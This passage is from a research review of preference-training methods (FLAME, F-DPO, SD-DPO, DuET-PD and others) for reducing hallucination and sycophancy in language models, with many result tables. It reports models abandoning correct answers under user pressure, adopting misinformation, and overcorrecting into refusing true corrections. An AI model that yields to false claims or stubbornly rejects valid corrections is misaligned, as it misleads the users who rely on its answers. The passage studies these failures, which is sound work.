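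| Human | Both | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 |
| Model's own | None | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 |
| Model's own | Both | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 |

Ordinary training made biographies less accurate at both stages. The pretrained model scored 53.1 when it had a few sample biographies to follow. SFT on human answers reduced this to 44.7, and DPO on helpfulness pairs then reduced it to 42.3. The DPO model wrote longer biographies than the SFT model, with 3.5 more true statements and 8.2 more false ones. On the AlpacaEval prompts, however, the same DPO stage raised the score by 3 points. False statements increased there too, but true ones increased proportionately more.

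The full method scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points above ordinary SFT and DPO. Most of this gain came from SFT. Changing only the SFT data raised the score by 4.0 points, while adding only the factual preference pairs raised it by 2.6. Even with the factual pairs, the DPO stage lowered the biography score from 49.5 to 47.9, because it added six true statements and nine false ones. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it raised the score by 7.3 points.

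Training on factual pairs alone removed more false statements, but it made the model less helpful. GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to the ordinary DPO model's in 40.8% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% for the full method, FLAME. Much of FLAME's benefit may come from saying less about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known figure, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one.

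These gains did not carry over to multiple-choice questions. On the simplest multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model picks the one true answer, Lin and colleagues report 30.8% after ordinary SFT, 30.5% after ordinary DPO and 30.5% for the full method. A model can improve its long answers by leaving out doubtful details, which it can't do in a multiple-choice test.

### Correcting the labels and pressing harder

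In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) instead corrected an existing preference dataset. Their method, F-DPO, uses labels that mark each answer as either factual or hallucinated (containing false or invented information).

F-DPO swaps the labels in a preference pair whenever the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. This step, called label flipping, leaves all other pairs unchanged. For example, if an annotator preferred a confident, well-written answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to a bare "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the chosen answer.

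F-DPO also changes the loss. Let m be the margin between the two answers, as in the ordinary DPO loss. Let d be 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label. The new loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β (m − λd) )

The constant λ sets how much further apart the two answers must move before the loss treats the pair as settled. In ordinary DPO, the push from each pair weakens as the margin grows. With the extra term, the weight on that push becomes

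σ( β (λd − m) )

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a λ of 100. If β is 0.1, a common value, the weight on a pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer changes like this:

| λ | At the start (m = 0) | At m = 10 | At m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Since the weight can't exceed 1, a large λ can at most double the initial push to separate the two answers. Its main effect is to keep that push from fading, so training continues to separate them long after ordinary DPO would have largely stopped. This fits the finding that values of λ from 50 to 100 gave similar results and higher ones added little.

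Training pressure that doesn't weaken carries a risk, because Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the usual weight could cause a model's text to degenerate. F-DPO keeps the usual weight on pairs whose answers have the same label, which make up more than half of its data. Helpfulness scores rose for all seven models on the main test, so there was no sign of a general collapse.

The data started from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer. A language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, which supplied more hallucinated ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs:

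- 20,000 with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one
- 15,000 with two factual answers
- 10,000 with two hallucinated answers

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven released chat models on these data. The baseline was standard DPO on the pairs with their original labels. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to held-out prompts for accuracy from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

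| Model | Released model | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than the released version, at 11.6% against 9.8%. The paper's claim that F-DPO consistently improves on the original models is wrong for Gemma-2-2B.

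Part of the harm from standard DPO came from wrongly ordered pairs, which trained the model to prefer a hallucinated answer. Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two repairs, flipping the labels and changing the loss, separately on five models. Qwen2-7B hallucinated at a rate of 23.8% after standard DPO. Flipping the labels reduced this to 17.6%, just below the released model's rate. Changing the loss alone reduced it to 15.0%, and doing both reduced it to 8.2%. The changed loss probably works without flipping because d is −1 for a wrongly ordered pair. With a λ of 100, this makes the pair's weight almost zero, so training ignores it. Gemma-2-9B was again an exception, and did slightly better with flipped labels and the ordinary loss (6.4%) than with full F-DPO (6.8%).

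Pairs in which both answers were hallucinated had no consistent effect. Removing them worsened the result for three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. Removing them improved the result for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

### How much to trust the judge

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o-mini's preferences. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This supports the scores in general but doesn't rule out a bias towards models trained on GPT-4o-mini's own labels.

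The judge's scores also depended on things other than truth. In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The standard DPO model complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy, on the grounds that the answer was illegal and unethical. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data, was instructed to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, even if they contained nothing false. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect refusals and more thorough answers.

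F-DPO helped much less on AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from outside the training dataset. Most of the models already had hallucination rates below 5% there, and F-DPO changed them only slightly. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on the main test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Before F-DPO, its rate was 42.4% on the main test compared with 1.7% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that its large gain depended heavily on the kind of prompt.

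TruthfulQA gives better evidence because its multiple-choice version needs no judge. Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the single correct answer first. MC2 gives credit across several true answers.

| Training | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 50.0% | 35.7% |
| SFT | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% | 36.2% |
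| F-DPO | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| SFT on factual answers | 39.3% | 29.6% |
| SFT on factual answers, then standard DPO | 45.2% | 34.0% |
| SFT on factual answers, then F-DPO | 56.1% | 51.5% |

Each MC1 score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 8.5-point rise from F-DPO is too large to be noise, but the 2.8-point fall from standard DPO could be. The bottom three rows are the most relevant to DPO after SFT. More SFT on factual answers made the released model much worse at choosing true statements. Both kinds of DPO then improved it, and F-DPO raised its score well above what it had been before the extra SFT.

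It is less clear why F-DPO succeeded on multiple-choice questions when FLAME did not. F-DPO's data may suit such a test better, because many of its rejected answers are close copies of correct ones with a few facts changed. Telling the two versions apart is like choosing between a true option and a plausible false one.

### Why another comparison favours standard DPO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary DPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, presented at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL. Of the methods they compared, DPO and KTO had the highest factual accuracy on prompts from outside the training data. KTO is a related method that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

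All the models started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. The preference data combined about 9,700 general prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset with about 10,800 prompts about safety. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B rated a model's answer at least as factual as the reference answer. "Sequential instructions" are harder prompts that ask for several things in turn.

| Training | AlpacaFarm test prompts | AlpacaEval | Sequential instructions |
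|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% |

These figures are for answers sampled with a normal amount of randomness. With very little randomness, DPO's lead over SFT on AlpacaEval shrank from 5.7 points to 1.4.

The starting model explains some of the disagreement with the F-DPO experiments. A 2023 model with only light SFT has a lot of room to improve through preference training. Chaduvula and colleagues started from finished chat models, most of which were already fairly accurate by their measure. Similarly, in their results, standard DPO helped the two models with hallucination rates above 40% and harmed the five with lower rates. On TruthfulQA, standard DPO lowered the released model's score but raised the score of the same model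 after SFT.

The data also differ. The F-DPO baseline's training data included pairs known to favour a hallucinated answer, so bad labels partly explain its poor result.

The judges also used different criteria. Janiak and colleagues define factual accuracy as both correctness and completeness, which favours the long answers that DPO tends to produce. In the FLAME experiments, ordinary DPO added both true and false statements. A judge assessing completeness could rate such an answer higher, while its FActScore might be lower. For summaries of Reddit posts, Janiak and colleagues used a classifier that detects only claims the post doesn't support. With little randomness in the sampling, DPO and SFT scored about the same, at 82.8% and 83.0%. Human raters agreed with the main judge's verdicts on factual accuracy 77.6% of the time, which is low enough to matter when the methods are only a few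 points apart.

### Pairs with no factual difference

Ranking by accuracy assumes that one answer in the pair is more accurate. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, showed how much damage DPO can do when neither is. To teach models new facts, they first continued pretraining on text containing the facts, then applied DPO with a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

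The model had already learned most of the facts before DPO. In one dataset, 85.2% of the rejected answers were correct. These correct answers differed from the chosen ones only in length, layout and wording, so DPO lowered their probability because of their style. An example from the other dataset asks how a character in a story reacts to seeing the Chrysler Building. Both answers give the same correct option, but one is 76 words long and the other is 116.

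Their remedy, SD-DPO, uses a language model to score how well the rejected answer agrees with the facts. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, SD-DPO swaps the two labels and gives the pair a smaller weight. Let p be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. The weight on each swapped pair is

w = p / (1 − p)

Suppose two pairs out of five have a factual difference and the other three differ only in style. Then w, the weight on each swapped pair, is ⅔. The two ordinary pairs push the style in one direction with a total force of 2, and the three swapped pairs push it back with a force of 3 × ⅔, also 2. The effects of style cancel, leaving the factual signal. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Tie training, an earlier remedy by Moya and colleagues, adds pairs of equally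 good answers and picks the winner at random. SD-DPO instead finds such pairs in the existing data and uses them to oppose the bias.

The main test used 8,819 facts that had changed over time, such as which club a footballer played for. The model had to give the new fact or the old one, depending on the period in question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | New fact | Old fact | Overall |
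|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 89.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Then standard DPO | 62.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% |
| Then SD-DPO | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

Standard DPO undid much of what the model had just learned, although every chosen answer was correct. It lowered the test score by 35.9 points for Qwen3-8B, where 86.8% of the rejected answers were also correct, but by only 1.1 points for a small Gemma model, where 26.6% were. This difference would be expected if the harm came from suppressing correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, and the test covers the same facts as the training data, so it measures recall of those facts rather than general accuracy.

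The gain was smaller on a separate test of questions about long stories. Accuracy rose from 56.2% before preference training to an average of 58.6% across three SD-DPO runs, taking the best checkpoint from each (standard deviation 1.75 points). Yamamoto and Kawahara also tried deleting the pairs whose rejected answer was correct, but standard DPO on the remaining pairs reached only 56.5%. The rejected answers that remained were wrong, but they also differed from the chosen ones in style, so the model could still learn that difference.

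## Experiments that train models to resist false claims in conversation

Preference pairs that rank answers by accuracy can train a model to make fewer false statements of its own, but they don't include a user who argues with it. Two research groups have built pairs from dialogues in which one side tries to change the other's mind. Each group trained one version of its model only to resist persuasion and another to resist false claims but accept true ones, then tested both versions on both kinds of claim.

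### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, took their dialogues from conversations between small models (7 to 8 billion parameters). The models discuss a trivia question, and a program explores alternative replies at each turn. This produces a tree with the question at the root, a branch for each reply, and the models' final answers at the tips. A reply scores well if its branches lead to correct answers. Of two replies at the same point, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer.

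In this invented example, two models disagree about who painted *The Night Watch*:

| Model | Possible reply | Branches that end with "Rembrandt" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which has answered Rembrandt | Defends Rembrandt | 3 of 4 | Chosen |
| A, which has answered Rembrandt | Switches to Vermeer | 1 of 4 | Rejected |
| B, which has answered Vermeer | Accepts Rembrandt | 4 of 4 | Chosen |
| B, which has answered Vermeer | Defends Vermeer | 1 of 4 | Rejected |

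The same rule rewards model A for resisting and model B for accepting. It requires only the correct answer to the question, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was reasonable. But it doesn't take reasons into account. If model B switches to Rembrandt only because model A repeated that answer, the reply still earns a high score. The method therefore rewards correct final answers, which is a looser standard than rewarding only justified changes of answer.

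Training has two steps, SFT on the preferred turns and then DPO on the pairs. For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a resist-only version and an accept-only version. They then measured how often persuasion led each model to adopt misinformation. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Version | Misinformation rate |
|---|---|
| Released chat model | 60.8% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% |
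| Balanced | 22.7% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% |

Balanced training achieved about five-sixths of the reduction that resist-only training achieved. Results for resist-only training varied widely, so its 7.6-point lead is uncertain. Accept-only training made the model much easier to mislead, which confirms that dialogue pairs can make the same model either more or less resistant to false claims.

A second test compared models' accuracy before and after the challenge "Are you sure?". Balanced training made models more resilient here too, although the question doesn't include a false answer for them to reject.

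A test in which the user is always wrong would make resist-only training look better, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built one that mixes persuasion towards wrong answers with persuasion towards right ones. Models trained only to resist persuasion or only to accept it did poorly on the kind they had not practised, and the model trained to do both had the best overall score.

### Teams of models

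Pairing a strong model with a weaker one tests both behaviours, because the strong model has to keep its answer when the weaker one is wrong, and the weaker one has to give way. Before balanced training, a team performed like its stronger or its weaker member depending on which model answered first. After training, the order mattered less and the stronger model consistently improved the weaker one's performance.

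The teams were trained on trivia questions but also improved on commonsense questions, which is evidence that the training carried over to a new subject. However, the setting stayed close to the training data, because two models were still discussing a question with a known answer. A model that improves in these debates may not cope as well with an angry customer or a forged document.

The method also worked when the dialogues used to train the 70-billion-parameter model came from models about a tenth of its size. As with delta learning, the models that wrote the training data could be weaker than the model trained on it, which makes the data much cheaper to produce.

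### Three turns of persuasion in two domains

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) presents DuET-PD, a test and training method that puts a simulated user in the conversation and compares two kinds of question. The 1,300 knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The 946 safety questions come from SALAD-Bench, and each has one safe option. One question is how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the correct option is to see a financial adviser instead.

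The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it is right, GPT-4o-mini's choice of the most plausible wrong option becomes the user's position. If it is wrong, the user argues for the correct option.
2. The user sends a message that names the supposedly correct answer and supports it with an appeal.
3. The program asks the original question again and records the model's choice, but leaves this check out of the conversation history.
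4. The user sends two more messages, each followed by another check.

Tan and colleagues repeat the conversation with seven techniques. Six appeal to evidence, logic, an expert, an institution, hope or fear. The seventh, repetition, just states the answer.

GPT-4o-mini wrote similar appeals for right and wrong answers. For a question about which kind of variable a functional analysis in psychology identifies, the messages for the right answer, "controlling", and for a wrong one, "dependent", both cite the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* and the American Psychological Association. The model receiving these messages cannot look up either source, so it has to rely on what it has already learned about functional analysis.

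By the third turn, the nine released models had lost an average of 79.3% of their correct answers on knowledge questions and 52.2% on safety questions. GPT-4o was the most robust on knowledge questions, but its accuracy still fell from 55.9% to 27.3%.

Arguments were little more persuasive than repetition for the seven open-weight models. They gave up 76.0% of their correct answers when the user merely repeated the wrong one, about the same as when the user cited an institution, and 65.8% when the user appealed to hope. Content mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which gave up 32.2% of their correct answers after repetition and 40.9% after an appeal to evidence. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models engage with the substance of an argument. If so, doing so led them to give up more correct answers here, because the arguments were for false ones.

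Newer versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen gave up more correct answers than their predecessors on both kinds of question. In A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), co-author Nancy Chen attributes the trend to developers optimising for helpfulness. She may be right, but DuET-PD did not test the cause, and successive releases differ in much more than their preference training.

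### The Resist and Holistic training sets

Tan and colleagues used half the questions for training and turned conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into preference pairs. Llama's own reply was the rejected one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen reply, which politely refuted the user if they were wrong, or thanked them and explained the mistake if they were right.

Each turn produced another preference pair, which rewarded the correct option when the program asked the question again. This matters because a model's reply to the user can differ from the answer it then gives. On one history question, the released Llama agreed that the answer was Lorenzo de' Medici, then chose a different man when asked again.

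Each training question yields 42 pairs, from seven techniques, three turns and two pairs per turn. The Resist set uses only conversations in which the user is wrong, and the Holistic set adds conversations in which the user is right. Both also contain one pair per question that rewards a correct first answer, for a total of 25,610 pairs in the Resist set and 48,332 in the Holistic set.

DPO training was a single pass with β = 0.1, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The next table compares the resulting models with the released model, both on its own and with a cautionary system prompt. The prompt contained instructions to weigh evidence carefully, accept correct information and not be swayed by information that might be wrong. All figures after persuasion are for the third turn, averaged over the seven techniques.

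| Questions | Version | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after misleading persuasion | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Released model | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge | Cautionary prompt | 37.4% | 2.0% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Knowledge | Resist | 36.5% | 34.1% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Knowledge | Holistic | 37.5% | 9.9% | 73.5% | 89.4% |
| Safety | Released model | 72.0% | 4.2% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
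| Safety | Cautionary prompt | 72.0% | 13.7% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Safety | Resist | 90.0% | 89.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety | Holistic | 89.0% | 76.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist training used only training pairs in which the user is wrong. As predicted, it made models extremely good at resisting misleading users, but they also almost stopped accepting corrections, especially on safety questions.

On safety questions, Holistic training balanced resisting misleading persuasion and accepting corrections well. Accuracy after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, and the model accepted about the same share of corrections as before. On knowledge questions, accuracy after misleading persuasion rose only from 1.3% to 9.9%, and the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. The paper's abstract and the article from A*STAR both give only the safety figures for Holistic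 training.

Combining the two columns on changed answers gives each model's final accuracy with a hypothetical user who disputes every answer and is right exactly when the model is wrong. On the knowledge questions, a model that always agreed with this user would finish with 63% right, because it had started with 63% wrong. The released Llama would also finish with 63% right, the Holistic model with 66% and the Resist model with 43%. On the safety questions, the released model would finish with 24% right, Holistic with 84% and Resist with 90%. Resist does best there because it gives few wrong first answers for the user to correct. Real users are not right or wrong in these proportions, so the ranking would depend on the users.

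### Why the safety gains were so much larger

A single Holistic model produced both sets of results, so any difference between them can't be due to differences between separately trained models. Tan and colleagues trained it on a mixture of 650 knowledge questions and 474 safety questions, then tested it on another 650 knowledge questions and 472 safety questions.

The accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between the domains. Accuracy after misleading persuasion includes questions the model got wrong at the start, so it cannot exceed the initial accuracy, which for the Holistic model was 37.5% on knowledge and 89.0% on safety. The share of initially correct answers that the model gave up does not have this limit, and it still differs greatly, at 73.5% on knowledge and 14.0% on safety.

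Some of the safety gain also came from better first answers. If the Holistic model had started from the released model's 72.0% and still given up the same share of its answers, it would have finished at about 62% instead of 76.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving up a smaller share of its answers.

The gap probably arises mainly because a model can often recognise the safe option from its wording. Safe options tend to advise against the plan or suggest a legal alternative, whatever the subject. A model that learns to defend such options can do the same on new questions without checking the user's claims. Right answers in physics or law share no comparable wording. This would also explain why accuracy before any persuasion rose by 17 points on safety questions but by only 0.2 points on knowledge questions.

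The chosen replies to the knowledge questions also relied on information Llama was not given, because GPT-4o-mini had the correct answers when it wrote its refutations. Llama has to judge whether the user is right without them, and it initially gets about five in eight of these questions wrong. Some of its correct answers may also be lucky guesses, which it would have little basis for defending. On average, the models in the study gave up 54.5% of their correct answers in psychology and 55.3% in biology, the two subjects with the highest initial accuracy, compared with 83.8% in engineering.

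The composition of the Holistic set may have widened the gap. The set is nearly balanced overall, with the user wrong on 583 questions and right on 541, but it is probably unbalanced within each domain. The user was right only where Llama had been wrong, and Llama was wrong much more often on knowledge than on safety. Judging from Llama's initial accuracy, the user was right in about 63% of the knowledge dialogues and 28% of the safety ones. A model could lower its loss by learning to agree with the user about knowledge and keep its answers on safety, which is roughly how the Holistic model behaves. Testing this would require balancing the dialogues within each domain and training again.

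The model may also have learned little from the added pairs on knowledge questions. The released Llama already accepted nearly every correction there, so its rejected reply would usually have agreed with the user, as the chosen one did. The replies in such a pair differ mainly in how GPT-4o-mini and Llama express agreement. Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments show how much harm DPO can do when two answers differ only in style. Here the acceptance of corrections fell by 9.3 points, even though nearly half of the training pairs rewarded it.

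The correction rates on safety questions also need some caution, because each describes a different set of questions. The released model got 132 of the 472 test questions wrong, the Holistic model 52 and the Resist model 47. The questions that the Holistic and Resist models still got wrong after training were presumably the hardest or the most debatable.

### Better judgement or greater reluctance

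A model can give up fewer correct answers either by getting better at recognising false claims or by becoming harder to persuade of anything. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, criticise earlier work on balanced training for reporting the two rates separately, because a model that concedes less often lowers both. They combine the rates with two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

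d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

H is the share of wrong answers that the model changes to the user's right answer, and F is the share of right answers that it changes to the user's wrong one. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. The sensitivity d′ is zero if the model changes its answer equally often whether the user is right or wrong, and grows as the model favours true corrections over false ones. The bias c is negative if the model changes its answers often and positive if it rarely does.

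The values below come from applying these formulas to the results from Tan and colleagues. They are approximate because the rates are averages over seven techniques and the models started with different sets of right and wrong answers.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: d′ | Knowledge: c | Safety: d′ | Safety: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Cautionary prompt | 0.6 | −1.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
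| Resist | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Holistic | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

On knowledge questions, Resist training changed the model from very compliant to very reluctant but left its sensitivity (d′) unchanged, so it refused more often without getting better at judging when to refuse. Holistic training increased sensitivity only slightly on these questions. On safety questions, it made the model much better at telling unsafe suggestions from safe corrections. The released model had a negative d′ on safety questions because it gave in more readily to unsafe suggestions than to safe corrections.

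The cautionary prompt barely affected the knowledge results. On safety questions it improved both rates, so it did more than make the model less likely to change its answers. The model still gave up 81.1% of its correct answers, however, and Tan and colleagues reasonably conclude that prompting is not enough.

Basta and colleagues gave seven newer models a stricter instruction, which was to treat a claim that rested only on the user's word as a reason to check again, and to change an answer only if the check or verifiable content supported the change. The instruction mostly shifted how readily the models conceded, and it improved d′, a measure of discrimination, for only one. Without it, only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citations the models could not check made five of the seven more likely to concede, while stronger wording made little difference.

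Tests of this kind may not show how a model behaves under pressure in other settings. In the same paper, Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents, whose policy allowed account changes only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke the policy under pressure, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. Giving way in a quiz did not predict breaking a clear rule when the system reported whether the user had passed verification.

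### How much training data

Tan and colleagues repeated the training with smaller portions of each dataset. The case for the balanced data looks weaker in these results than in the full-size comparison.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
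| Resist, 20% | 5,404 | 72.1% | 92.3% | 13.6% | 64.8% |
| Resist, 40% | 10,764 | 24.2% | 50.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Resist, 100% | 25,610 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic, 20% | 10,234 | 84.3% | 96.5% | 24.6% | 86.4% |
| Holistic, 40% | 20,382 | 80.0% | 94.2% | 18.9% | 80.1% |
| Holistic, 100% | 48,332 | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Training on a fifth of the Resist data gave nearly the same result as training on all of the Holistic data, with about a ninth as many pairs. On knowledge questions, the model trained on the smaller Resist set gave up slightly fewer right answers and accepted slightly more corrections. On safety questions, it gave up about as many right answers, but its rate of accepting corrections was 5.6 points lower. For this model, then, training on one-sided data and stopping early achieved much of what balanced training did.

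The balanced data did make the outcome less sensitive to the amount of training. Doubling the Resist data from 20% to 40% cut the acceptance of safety corrections from 64.8% to 10.4%, whereas doubling the Holistic data cut it from 86.4% to 80.1%. A developer who trained slightly too long on one-sided pairs could end up with a model that rejects most safety corrections.

More Holistic data was not clearly better either. On safety questions, the smallest Holistic run accepted more corrections than the released model (86.4% against 71.7%) and gave up far fewer right answers. With further training, the model resisted more false claims but accepted fewer corrections. Tan and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of Holistic data may be the most efficient choice, which is consistent with the table. Each row describes a single trained model, so small differences between rows could be due to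 chance.

Ma and colleagues tested yielding and updating on four datasets and likewise found that training on both objectives together only partly removed the conflict between them.

### Starting from finished chat models

Both studies began with chat models that Meta or another developer had released after preference training. Llama-3.1-70B, which had a 60.8% misinformation rate, and Llama-3.1-8B, which abandoned 96.7% of its knowledge answers, had both already been through this training when they produced those results. The two studies measure the effect of further training, so the retraining experiments by Blank and colleagues are better evidence about the original preference stage.

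The two studies also used DPO differently. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first ran a new round of SFT on the preferred turns, so the misinformation rates for their trained models reflect both steps, and comparing them with the released model's rates doesn't show how much DPO added. Tan and colleagues applied DPO directly to the chat model, which makes their before-and-after comparison easier to interpret. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all of their chosen replies and Llama all of the rejected ones, so the training could also pick up differences between the two models' writing. The comparison between Resist and Holistic is more reliable because both sets use the same pair of models.

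The size of the gains probably also depends on how easily the model was misled before the extra training. Tan and colleagues retrained only Llama-3.1-8B, which was the most easily misled of the nine released models in both domains. Gemma-2-9B gave up only 26.6% of its correct safety answers without extra training, so training it on the same pairs would have much less room to improve it and could still make it somewhat less open to correction.

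## Whether resistance can be trained without stubbornness

A lower flip rate may only mean that a model is more stubborn, as it mostly did for the Resist model in the DuET-PD experiments. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing remedies for sycophancy often overcorrect, leaving models that reject true statements from users and defend their own mistakes. Studies that count only changes from right to wrong answers can't detect this. Yang and colleagues, for example, focused on those changes in their SycEval measurements, so their results don't show which checkpoints were better at accepting corrections.

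### Testing both behaviours

Ma and colleagues trained models with DPO to find out whether making a model yield less to unsupported challenges also makes it less likely to change its answer when it should. In their test, the model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user replies "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X is a wrong answer. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short passage that supports the right one. The passage appears either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, introduced by "I think".

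The questions come from four datasets:

- TruthfulQA: 120 test questions about common misconceptions, with passages from Wikipedia
- PopQA: 1,000 questions about obscure people, places and works, with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia page
- EX-FEVER: 1,000 claims to label true or false, with an explanation from the dataset
- AQuA: 247 arithmetic word problems, with a worked solution

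A separate set of questions from the same datasets supplied the training data and the baseline rates. These are the baselines for the four released chat models, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
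| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Gemma gave up 96.4% of its right answers on EX-FEVER but only 20.0% on AQuA. On TruthfulQA, no model corrected more than 17.1% of its wrong answers after seeing the reference notes, perhaps partly because some of the notes don't state the answer outright. One question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The note describes Nauru as the third-smallest country and Monaco as the second-smallest after Vatican City, and gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco. The model still has to infer that the two smallest countries don't qualify, which leaves Nauru. A model that keeps its wrong answer here may have missed that inference rather than been stubborn.

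### What DPO changed

Ma and colleagues built three training sets for each model. In the anti-pressure set, the chosen reply keeps a right answer when the user objects. In the updating set, it switches to the right answer when presented with evidence. The joint set combines the two. For Llama-3.1, these sets contained 336, 875 and 1,211 preference pairs.

The next table shows the results for two of the models on the test questions. Each cell gives the percentage-point changes in yielding, updating from a reference note, and updating from the user's claim, in that order. In a good result, the first number is negative and the other two are positive.

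| Model and training set | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, anti-pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 |
| Llama-3.1, updating | +20.7 / +7.8 / +7.7 | −26.4 / +11.5 / +18.8 | +4.2 / −12.5 / +9.1 | +11.7 / +15.0 / −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1, joint | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |
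| Qwen3, anti-pressure | +12.6 / +12.6 / +11.3 | +17.4 / +2.3 / +5.7 | +4.5 / −6.3 / −4.9 | +9.9 / −1.7 / +2.3 |
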